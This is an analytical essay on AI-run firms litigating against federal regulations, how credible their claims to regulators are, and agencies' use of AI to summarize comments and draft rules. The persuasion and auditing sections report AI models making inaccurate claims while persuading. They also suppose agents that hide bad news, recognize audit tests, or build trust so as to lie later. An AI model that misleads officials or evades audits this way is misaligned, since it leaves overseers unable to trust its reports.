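A tenfold fall is optimistic, because AI doesn't reduce every part of the cost equally. If $200,000 of the original $600,000 pays a lawyer to check, sign and argue the case, and AI cuts the other $400,000 by 90%, the total is $240,000. The company would still challenge the reporting requirement but not the equipment standard. In this example, the company doesn't bring the weakest case because of the lawyer's fee, even if the lawyer would have taken it.

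### Why agencies lose more easily since 2024

A company that challenges a federal rule can argue that the agency reasoned badly or that it broke the law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge asks whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and gave a sensible explanation, not whether the judge would have chosen the same rule. An AI agent could search a rule's whole record for objections the agency failed to answer, including those in the company's own comments.

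Legal challenges to an agency's reading of a statute became stronger on June 28, 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, *Chevron* had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges read it differently. Judges must now decide independently what a statute means, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. The Court kept deferential review for agencies' policy choices and findings of fact. A company can therefore get a fresh decision on whether a statute covers its type of plant, but not on whether the agency picked the best emissions limit for that plant.

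In practice, law and policy are hard to separate. In a discussion of *Loper Bright* and three other rulings from the same term on CleanLaw (2024), a Harvard podcast, an environmental law specialist complained that the Supreme Court was taking over "a lot of policy calls" as well as legal decisions.

A change in doctrine can matter as much as cheaper labor. If *Loper Bright* raised the chance of defeating the reporting requirement from 20% to 30%, the expected gain would be $650,000, and the company would sue even if the lawsuit still cost $600,000.

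Companies can also now challenge rules that hurt them only indirectly. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel companies challenged California's vehicle emissions standards, which apply to carmakers. The New Republic reports that the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to let the suit proceed. An AI-run firm might therefore be able to challenge in court the rules that govern its customers.

### Old rules and new plaintiffs

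In 2011 the Federal Reserve capped the fee that a shop pays a bank on most debit card purchases at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price. Retailers sued because they thought the cap was higher than Congress allowed, and they lost in 2014. In 2021 two North Dakota trade groups challenged the cap again. The government replied that they had missed the six-year deadline for suing, so the groups added a plaintiff, a truck stop called Corner Post that had opened in 2018, and left the rest of their complaint almost unchanged.

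In *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the six-year limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff, not when the agency issues it, so Corner Post had sued in time. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned that rich litigants could now "game the system by creating new entities or finding new plaintiffs". Vladeck, in *89. Destabilizing the Administrative State*, gives the example of an interest group that forms a new corporation to challenge a 60-year-old rule.

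An AI agent could create such plaintiffs at little cost, since it can form a company, open an online shop and run it. If the shop made 1,000 debit card sales of $40 each, with each fee capped at 23 cents, it would pay at most $230 in fees. Its injury would be the part of those fees that exceeds what Congress allowed, but courts don't normally require a large loss.

Courts require a real injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said that plaintiffs cannot create a right to sue by harming themselves out of fear of a speculative threat. A shop that trades is in a better position than an empty company, but a judge could still be suspicious of one that opened a month before it sued and had hardly any customers. It is unclear how much business would be enough, because, as Justice Jackson objected in her dissent in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the majority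 in that case never said exactly when the injury occurs.

Many of the rules that companies would gain most from overturning have deadlines shorter than the default six years. The Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024) explains that the decision covers only the default limit, although courts will probably consider extending its reasoning to some other statutes. Companies generally have 60 days to challenge a national rule issued under the Clean Air Act, such as the 90 toxic air pollution rules that Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied. Certain challenges under the Clean Water Act have a 120-day limit. A company formed years after such a rule was issued would usually be too late to challenge it.

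The Court also left open whether a company can complain about a flawed comment process from before the company existed. If it can't, a new AI-run firm would have to argue that the rule itself breaks the law, the kind of argument *Loper Bright* helps most. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the *Corner Post* opinion, expected few new suits to cause trouble, because companies usually challenge major rules at once and later judges can rely on the earlier decisions. But a federal appeals court's rulings don't bind courts in other circuits, so the 2014 decision in Washington upholding the debit card rule didn't bind the North Dakota court where Corner Post sued.

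Whether a new plaintiff's win helps other firms depends on the remedy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a court could help Corner Post only by vacating the rule, which cancels it for everyone. Corner Post is not a bank, so an order barring the agency from enforcing the rule against it would have achieved nothing. If courts can vacate rules, a small new firm could free a whole industry from a rule that older firms can no longer challenge. Several other justices have questioned whether courts have this power, and the Congressional Research Service described the issue as unresolved in October 2024.

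Judges can also punish abusive filings. Whoever signs a document in a federal case certifies that its legal arguments are reasonable and that its purpose is not to cause unnecessary delay or expense. This should deter an operator who files dozens of hopeless cases through different shell companies. It is much less useful against a plausible claim from someone who also profits from delay.

AI-run plaintiffs would probably add little where new businesses are common. The trade groups in North Dakota didn't need to create a company, because they could find a real truck stop that accepted debit cards. A company created to sue would be more useful in an industry that few companies enter, but those industries often require plants or licenses that an AI agent can't obtain cheaply.

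### What AI has done to legal work

AI still makes mistakes in complex legal work, though it is improving quickly. Zhang and colleagues report results from a test by the legal software company Harvey in which models attempt whole legal assignments. In October 2026 the best model met every requirement on about 25% of the tasks, up from 7% in May. In a separate evaluation, one model met about 83% of the individual requirements. These figures are compatible because a model with an 83% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would meet all ten only about 16% of the time. In a lawsuit, one missed deadline or overlooked precedent can lose the case.

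Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which publishes three other legal benchmarks. In one of them, no model completed a whole case, but the results on Harvey's test don't depend on micro1's benchmarks.

Large companies' legal bills do not seem to have fallen yet. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 largest US law firms rose 13% in 2025, while billable hours at a sample of 50 of them rose only 0.1%. Their hourly rates rose by about 9%, and standard rates at the top firms passed $1,000, compared with roughly $600 elsewhere. This may be because clients are moving routine work to cheaper firms, which leaves the expensive firms with clients who care less about price. That shift began before generative AI. A company might still pay $1,000 an hour to challenge an important rule, so the tenfold fall in the example remains hypothetical.

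The clearest change is among people who sue without lawyers. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that for many years at least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. That share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, and nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. An AI detector flagged 1% of the complaints they sampled from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used a different measure and found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI became widely available.

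AI may not explain the whole increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings by people with and without lawyers had been rising since 2021, before ChatGPT. However, the share filed without lawyers was flat until 2023. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, since local changes at a court should affect both. By 2025 the share without lawyers had risen 6.6 percentage points more in ordinary cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends.

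More filings have not clearly led to more victories. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes how a software engineering manager at Google and his son used AI to draft and file their own complaints, with some early success. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes a document that has the form of a legal argument from one that works. Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

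These findings are only indirect evidence about challenges to regulation. Shah and Levy found the increase in cases where the main task is to tell a story clearly, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, but not in patent or securities cases. A company challenging a rule must usually find a legal error in a long official record, which is closer to the work in patent and securities cases.

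Invented citations are a particular danger. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his writing. A fine of that size would hardly deter an AI-run firm, but its lawyer could lose other clients because of the public embarrassment. An agent can check whether a cited case exists far more cheaply than a person can, so this error should become rarer, though checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder.

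### Crowded courts and cheaper opponents

AI can multiply lawsuits, but only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships. Shah and Levy counted the documents and events that courts recorded in the first 180 days of cases involving people without lawyers. By spring 2025, the count per court was 158% above its earlier average. These cases still finished about as quickly as before, so courts have apparently coped so far.

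Slower courts would help a company if a judge has blocked the rule until the case ends, because the company could put off complying for longer. But if the rule stays in force, the company must keep complying while it waits, and an eventual victory is worth less. A firm that sues mainly for delay therefore needs to persuade a judge early on that its case is strong, and filing more pages won't accomplish that.

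Agencies can use AI to defend themselves. Suppose defending a rule costs an agency $300,000, and AI reduces that to $30,000. The agency then has much less reason to settle a weak case just to save money. But if companies file ten times as many suits, the total bill is the same. Companies also choose which rules to attack and when, while the agency has to defend all of them. However, the agency can reuse its research when several plaintiffs attack the same rule.

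Public interest groups may gain more than companies, since legal costs have kept many of them out of court. They could sue over weak rules, or over an agency's failure to issue a rule that Congress required. Like companies, they must show a real injury, usually to one of their members. They could also ask to defend a rule that a new administration has stopped defending, though judges don't always allow it.

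## Whether officials believe what AI-run firms tell them

A comment or a study changes an official's mind only if she believes it. She needs what a company knows about its costs and equipment, but she also knows that the company might profit from misleading her. Economists call influencing officials by giving them information "informational lobbying." Their models help show when an official has reason to believe a firm that has no trusted person to speak for it.

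### Advice from an interested party

The simplest models involve cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased adviser can still convey useful but rough information. For example, a company that knows a filter costs $13 million might credibly say that it costs between $10 million and $20 million. The official would not believe an exact figure, because the company would have an incentive to exaggerate it a little. The ranges can be narrower when the two sides want similar things. If their interests are directly opposed, the official learns nothing, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

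*Grossman Helpman (2001)* (2010), a set of online notes on a book by the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, gives a condition for honesty when only two answers are possible. Suppose an official must decide how many hours of safety testing to require. The right number is either 10 or 20, and only the company knows which. The company wants slightly more testing than necessary because testing hurts its smaller rivals, but not too much because it must pay for its own tests.

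If the right number is 10 and the company wants 3 extra hours, it would prefer a rule of 13. Telling the truth gets it 10, 3 hours too few, while claiming 20 gets it 20, 7 hours too many, so it tells the truth. A company that wanted 8 extra hours would lie, because 20 is closer than 10 to its preferred 18. The official can rely on the company as long as it wants no more than 5 extra hours, half the gap between 10 and 20.

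The official could also require 15 hours whatever the company says. The company then has no reason to be accurate, so she loses nothing by continuing to ignore it. This outcome is always possible in the model. If officials assumed that everything AI-run firms told them was worthless, they could help make it so by giving the firms less reason to be accurate.

These models do not require the adviser to be human. An official could believe an AI-run firm without anyone vouching for it if she knew that its interests were close to hers. The firm may also need to convince only its allies. *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg, 2017) presents a model in which interest groups that find access costly prefer to inform friendly legislators, who then persuade less sympathetic colleagues. Those colleagues would hear the firm's argument from a person.

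### Why an expensive submission is easier to believe

Jan Potters and Frans van Winden added a cost of lobbying to this kind of model in 1992. Suppose relaxing a rule is worth $1 million to a company that would otherwise have to close a plant, and $300,000 to a company that falsely claims it would. If a convincing submission costs $500,000, only the first company will pay for one. The submission is then a costly signal, a message that is believable because a company making a false claim would lose money by sending it. If the cost falls to $5,000, both companies will file, and the official can no longer tell from a filing whether the claim is true.

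Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014) proved in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)* that lobbying can also be a partly reliable signal when its cost is intermediate and the official already leans toward the lobbyist's position.

An honest company can benefit from having to spend money on lobbying. Karabay (2009), in *Lobbying Under Asymmetric Information*, modeled a firm that wants an export subsidy and knows more than the government about foreign demand. The cost of lobbying can leave both the firm and the government better off, because it makes the firm's message credible. By the same logic, an AI-run firm with a good case could be worse off if its messages cost almost nothing to produce.

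### When false claims cost as little as true ones

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the official loses. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company's claim is true. She knows that 80% of companies with true claims back them up with a detailed submission, but only 20% of those with false claims do, because inventing consistent engineering figures is harder than reporting real ones. After she receives a detailed submission, the chance that the claim is true is

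(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

Now suppose AI makes detailed submissions so cheap that 95% of companies with true claims and 90% of those with false ones file them. The same calculation gives a 51% chance that a claim backed by a detailed submission is true, so she learns almost nothing from the submission. If she relaxes rules only when she is at least 70% sure, an honest company that used to convince her no longer does. It still has to file in detail, because the chance that a claim is true falls to 33% if the company submits nothing detailed.

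These percentages are invented, but *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) reaches a similar result in theory, showing that communication comes to resemble pure cheap talk as the cost of misreporting becomes small. The example concerns only what the official can infer from the effort behind a submission. Facts she can check keep their value however little effort it takes to write them down.

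### Job applications after ChatGPT

No one seems to have measured this effect on regulators, but Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured it on employers. They used internal records from Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for small digital jobs, covering about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own tool for writing application letters in April 2023. Galdin and Silbert used an AI model to score how closely each letter responded to the job description.

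| Improvement of one standard deviation | Equivalent price cut before ChatGPT | Equivalent price cut in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A more tailored letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| A higher reputation score on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The figures show how much an applicant would have had to lower their price to get the same increase in their chances of being hired. Most of the jobs paid between $30 and $250, so a good letter had been worth a lot.

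On a freelancing site before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Letters written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 on an 18-point scale, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT, but the AI-written letters that took longer scored slightly lower. By 2024, letters' scores varied more than before but no longer predicted a five-star rating, so clients could learn much less from the differences.

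Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation was a poor replacement because, together with the other characteristics clients could see, it explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer.com, also found that letters became less informative, but found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. It warns that the harm could be greater in markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives to letters.

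Regulators may be in that position. A client on Freelancer.com can see an applicant's past ratings and usually learns within days whether the new program works, while an official who relaxes a rule to save a plant may never learn whether it would have closed. But the typical application took less than two minutes to write and contained little a client could check, whereas a technical comment contains figures an agency can test. The Freelancer.com results are therefore better evidence about general arguments and expressions of concern than about data.

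### A conference that made authors explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organizers say AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, they limited each author to five papers and made all submissions public under the authors' names. STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that every author must be human and takes responsibility for the work.

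Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must appear on screen, AI may not give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC still received 1,665 submissions, according to its website, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organizers had thought reasonable to expect. The organizers call the policies experiments and will not announce the accepted papers until February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the videos helped.

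The video requirement adds back some of the effort that AI removed, since a person has to understand the paper well enough to present it. An agency could similarly question companies at a hearing, but it would mainly want to know whether a company's claims are true, while STOC wants to know whether authors understand their work. If the agency let an AI agent answer for an AI-run firm, the agent could probably answer questions about the firm's submission better than most human witnesses. Its fluency would be weak evidence that the submission was true, because it could probably defend a false claim just as well.

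### How well AI persuades

People can find an argument convincing even when it is cheap to produce. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on AI persuasion with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it with one of 19 AI models. The statements covered 707 issues, and conversations meant to persuade lasted about nine minutes on average.

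When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. When told to focus on facts and evidence, they moved opinions by 10.6 points. Conversations with two of OpenAI's models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Facts mattered much more than personal tailoring. Giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. An AI agent that studied an official's speeches might therefore persuade her more by giving her more evidence than by appealing to her values.

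The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

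The inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion, and may instead be a side effect of producing so many claims. Telling one model to make things up led it to make more false claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive. An AI-run firm that trained its agent only to win officials over could therefore mislead them without anyone intending it.

### Why officials may react differently

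Survey participants had little reason to check what a model told them, and they would probably never deal with it again. They had nothing at stake, since they reported an opinion and did not have to act on it. But an official may deal with the same company for years, and has to defend her decision to superiors and perhaps to a court. She also has expert staff and often hears from the company's opponents.

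This makes inaccuracy much riskier. At 22 claims per conversation, a 30% error rate means six or seven false claims. If the official's staff or the company's opponents had a 10% chance of catching each one, they would have about a 50% chance of catching at least one. In the average condition that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, with 5.6 claims and a 16% error rate, that chance would be about 9%. The 10% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each false claim is equally hard to spot. But a company that must deal with the same official again has good reason to give up some persuasiveness for accuracy.

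Officials might also be easier to persuade than the participants were, because far fewer people already have opinions about valve testing than about immigration or taxes. On an obscure rule, an official may have no expert on the subject and hear from only one side. But she may not have time for the long conversations in which the models were most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test officials, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

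### How often an official has to check

*Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen 1993) models how checking limits lying. A lobbyist tells a politician that voters favor a change, and the politician, who wants to do what voters want, can pay to find out whether this is true. If he always checked, no lobbyist would lie and checking would be wasted effort. If he never checked, every lobbyist would claim voter support, whether or not it existed. He therefore checks some of the time, and lobbyists without voter support sometimes lie.

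In this model, the politician has to check with probability

1 − (cost of lobbying ÷ value of success).

If lobbying costs $100,000 and success is worth $500,000, the politician checks 80% of the time. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, he has to check 99% of the time, and he makes fewer mistakes because he checks almost everything. The rate of bluffing depends partly on the cost of checking, but not on the cost of lobbying. Suppose that a mistake costs the politician the equivalent of $100,000 and that 60% of the claims lobbyists could make are false. If a check costs $20,000, 17% of lobbyists with false claims bluff. If a check costs $5,000, only 3.5% do. An agency's own AI tools could therefore make companies more honest by making checks cheaper.

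Real agencies have limited staff and cannot check more whenever lobbying becomes cheaper. If they check too rarely, penalties have to deter bluffing instead. Rasmusen's model has no penalty for lying, but it is easy to add one. The table shows the penalty needed to make bluffing unprofitable when a submission costs $5,000 and success is worth $500,000.

| Chance that the agency checks | Penalty needed |
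|---|---|
| 10% | $4.45 million |
| 25% | $1.48 million |
| 50% | $490,000 |
| 80% | $119,000 |
| 99% | None |

US law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. But if an AI agent made the statement on its own initiative, intent would be as hard to prove as when an agent offers someone a job. Also, many claims companies make about rules are forecasts, which are hard to call lies even when they turn out to be wrong.

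### Ways to be believed without a trusted human

An AI-run firm could publish its data and the code it used to analyze them, so that the agency and the firm's opponents could repeat the analysis. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable information as opposite extremes. When information is verifiable, a company can keep quiet but cannot lie, and an official who knows that it is withholding something can assume the worst. But if the company publishes only its favorable tests, she may not know that there were others. An AI-run firm could make missing results easy to spot by registering every test with an outside organization before running it.

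Published code does not show that the data are real. Someone, such as an independent auditor, may have to visit the plant and compare the published readings with the meters. The auditor could also read the agent's logs and run a copy of the agent through thousands of invented cases to see whether it hides bad news when lying would benefit the firm, which can't be done with a person. The test would be less useful if the agent could recognize it, or if the firm later changed the agent's model or instructions. An auditor who depends on the firm for future work might also be too lenient.

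The firm could also post a bond, money it would lose if an independent reviewer found its statement false. US mining companies already post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. An agency probably could not demand a bond from everyone who comments on a rule, since the comment process is open to the public, but a firm could offer one. An honest firm that posted $490,000 for a year would give up about $24,500 in interest at 5%. A dishonest firm with a 50% chance of being caught would also expect to lose $245,000 of the bond. The bond is therefore a costly signal, and AI does not make it cheaper.

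A bond could also cover a forecast, such as a claim that a filter will cost at least $10 million, but the firm would then have a reason to overspend on the filter. Honest firms could also lose their bonds if the reviewer made a mistake. No agency seems to have tried bonds for comments, so it is uncertain how well they would work in practice.

An AI-run firm could build credibility through a track record, which would need no new institution. Suppose an official thinks a firm is 50% likely to be reliable. A reliable firm's claims always survive checking, while an unreliable firm's claims survive 80% of the time. After ten successful checks in a row, she should be about 90% sure that the firm is reliable. If she checks only one claim in ten, the firm has to make about 100 claims to pass ten checks, which an AI agent could do quickly by answering routine questions. But a patient firm could be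 accurate about small matters so that officials would believe it when it lied about a large one.

It is also unclear whether a record of accuracy would belong to the firm or to the model that runs it. If the firm replaces the model, the firm's past accuracy is a weaker guide to its future behavior. Many firms may run on the same model, so officials might judge them together, and one firm's lies could make the others less believable. The model's developer would then have a commercial reason to make it honest. A firm's own instructions could still lead an honest model to leave out inconvenient facts.

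### Firms that can start again

Reputation deters lying only if the liar cannot easily escape it. A human lobbyist who deceives an official may lose years of income and cannot become someone else, but a company's owner can close it and form another with a new name and the same AI agent.

Suppose a lie would earn a firm $500,000 and has a 30% chance of being discovered. A chemical plant that would lose $3 million in business and goodwill if officials stopped trusting it faces an expected loss of $900,000, so it has reason to be honest. A consultancy with no plant and few customers might be able to replace itself with a new firm for $20,000, which makes its expected loss only $6,000 and the lie profitable. If the consultancy had little money, a fine would do little to deter it, but a bond would help because the firm has to pay it in advance. A firm's reason to be honest depends on what it would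 lose by closing, so an AI-run firm with valuable permits, equipment or long contracts has a reputation to protect even if it has no human staff.

Firms that could disappear without losing anything give officials a reason to distrust all new firms, including honest ones. Rasmusen compares lobbying with theories of advertising in which a seller spends heavily to show that it expects customers to come back. A new AI-run firm could similarly try to earn officials' trust by paying for audits long before it needed a favor, because the expense would make sense only if it planned to stay in business.

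Academic conferences already restrict newcomers in this way. CVPR's *Author Guidelines* for 2027 allow researchers to submit up to 25 papers each to this leading computer vision conference, but only one if neither they nor their co-authors have had a paper accepted at a listed venue. A regulator could similarly give less weight to unverified claims from firms with no history. Owners could get around this by buying old companies, so the regulator would need to track who owned and ran each firm, as well as its name.

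## Agencies that use AI to read comments and write rules

US agencies increasingly use AI to summarize public comments, and staff work from the summaries. A firm's argument may therefore reach a person only if the AI includes it in the summary. An official who hasn't read what the firm sent can't judge whether the firm is believable.

Agencies sometimes adopt commenters' words, so what reaches officials matters. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used AI to match them with proposed and final rules. Agencies copied wording from about 11% of the matched comments on provisions they later changed, and from 26% of those on provisions they added. Human checkers agreed with 80% of a sample of the cases that the AI had labeled as copying. These rates probably overstate the comments' effect, because agencies might have chosen some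 of the same words anyway.

### What the tools do

Agencies have sorted comments for decades. At a July 2026 panel, the regulation professor Cary Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories (GovExec, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven federal agencies now report using AI for this work.

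The tools differ in what they show officials. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Justice Department's Docketscope, which flags duplicate and computer-generated comments, groups the rest by topic and picks out the arguments the agency must consider. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool that labels each commenter as for, against or neutral, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. CDO Magazine reports that its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said complicated rules attract tens of thousands of comments, which the department needs to digest quickly.

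An AI tool that lists the arguments in public comments shows an official which objections to answer, while one that tallies support and opposition draws her attention to numbers, even though comments are not votes. A firm that organizes mass letters would gain more from the tally than from the list, unless the tool also removes duplicates and fakes.

### SweetREX and the plan to draft rules with Gemini

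Some officials want AI to write the rules too. In summer 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, presented a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The instructions and slides, released as HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), divide the work as follows.

| Stage | Software | People |
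|---|---|---|
| Review existing rules | Recommends what to keep or delete | Accept or reject each recommendation |
| Propose a change | Drafts the public notice and the edited regulation | Lawyers edit the draft and send it for White House review |
| Read comments | Groups and summarizes them by argument | Merge similar groups and select arguments for the final rule |
| Write the final rule | Drafts it from the selected arguments | Edit and submit it |

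People were to make every decision, but the process favored deletion. The instructions called the proposed eliminations "the default case". Staff were asked to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool had marked for deletion, but only about one to justify deleting a section that it had marked to keep. This default would have helped a firm that wanted a rule gone, even if the firm had lobbied no one. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that would be capture only if industry had sought the default and helped to bring it about.

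DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly (*DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*). It is unclear whether HUD ever used SweetREX. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

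In January 2026 ProPublica reported that DOT planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he said. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing rules. One employee recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

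A staff member said DOT had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. But two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted that the department was as far ahead as it claimed, and one called the effort "very much a marketing thing". Under DOT's July 2026 AI policy, the oversight required for an AI system depends on the system's impact and on how often and how persistently the department uses it (DOT, 2026).

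Justin Ubert, a DOT transit official, predicted that people would eventually do little more than monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". If he is right, an AI-run firm's agent would write mainly for another AI system, and that system's tendencies could matter as much as an official's preferences.

### Whether models prefer text written by models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether AI models favor things that other models describe. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. Each model then saw a human and an AI description of the same item and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick the first text they see. They also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written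 what.

| Item described | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific paper | 61% | 78% |
| Film | 58% | 70% |

If GPT-4 wrote better descriptions, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. But the human comparison is weak because it relied on only 13 research assistants. There was also almost no gap for film summaries by GPT-3.5, an older model, which people chose 57% of the time and models 56%.

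Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that none of the texts was labeled, so the models may not have been responding to AI authorship itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data and confirmed the main result, but found no sign that models favored their own writing over that of other models. The data were sufficient to detect such a preference if it exceeded about 4 percentage points. If comment tools share the general preference for model-written text, an AI-run firm could benefit whichever model the agency used.

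That is a big assumption, because recommending one of two products is a different task from summarizing thousands of comments, and all five models are at least two years old. No one seems to have tested whether agencies' tools treat AI-written comments better. The advantage over other companies would also shrink as they started using AI to write their comments, which would leave people who write their own letters at a disadvantage.

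### Whose points survive a summary

Kim and colleagues tested whether a commenter's identity affects AI summaries. They took 182 real comments, removed personal details and added names and occupations that suggested different races, genders and social positions. Eight models then produced more than 106,000 summaries. Race and gender had no consistent effect. When the same comments were attributed to a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, the summaries were about 1% less similar to the original and their language was 0.7 of a school grade simpler.

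An earlier abstract, *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, reported much stronger bias in initial tests, with models averaging below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means equal treatment. Its tests also varied other traits, such as age and political affiliation, so the results do not directly conflict. The later study is better evidence, because its researchers registered their methods in advance and reported the effects on meaning, length and tone separately. But they gave the models only a brief instruction to summarize each comment, so agencies' customized tools may behave differently.

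The quality of the argument affected the summaries more consistently than the commenter's identity did. Well-argued, well-organized comments received more faithful summaries, while added spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference. Cheap AI writing would therefore help a firm mainly by improving its arguments rather than its prose.

A summary of a whole consultation can omit entire points of view. Canada's government used AI, with human review, to process responses to a consultation on its AI strategy. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compares about 5,250 responses on two topics with the official six-sentence summary of each topic. On average, the responses were 8% to 9% less similar to the official summary than to six responses drawn at random.

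This comparison is somewhat unfair to the government, since members of the public write more like one another than like an official summary. Mahajan also classed 15% to 17% of participants as excluded, but the cutoff was one standard deviation below the average, which would exclude about 16% of people in any bell-shaped distribution. The differences between groups are more informative. The cutoff excluded 88% of participants who distrusted technology and its oversight, but none of those who wrote about workforce skills. It is unclear whether AI caused this difference, because there was no human-written summary for comparison.

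If other summaries follow the same pattern, they will preserve requests to adjust a policy better than objections to the policy as a whole. That would benefit many companies, because they often want one clause changed.

Models may also have leanings that affect the rules they help draft. Spangher and colleagues asked several models how 558 sets of proposed rules should change, then compared the answers with real comments. About 86% of GPT-5 mini's points recommended modifying a proposal and 5% opposed it. Among people's points, 44% recommended changes and 30% were opposed. Where GPT-4o mini and a real commenter addressed the same point, the model agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with labor unions 38%. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. Other human commenters also tended to disagree with unions, so not all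 of the gap comes from the models. The study did not test Gemini, the model DOT planned to use.

### Less overload, but less judgment of sources

Automated reading reduces information overload, and with it the advantage of industries that can file more material than others can read. An agency whose software finds every distinct objection in 10,000 pages has less reason to concede a point for lack of time. The software can also list the arguments from a nonprofit's two-page comment alongside those from a trade association's 500 pages.

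*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies publish AI-written explanations of a proposal and the evidence behind it, so that people without lawyers could follow the dispute. AI could then help them put what they know into a form officials can use, or help them see that they have no relevant objection.

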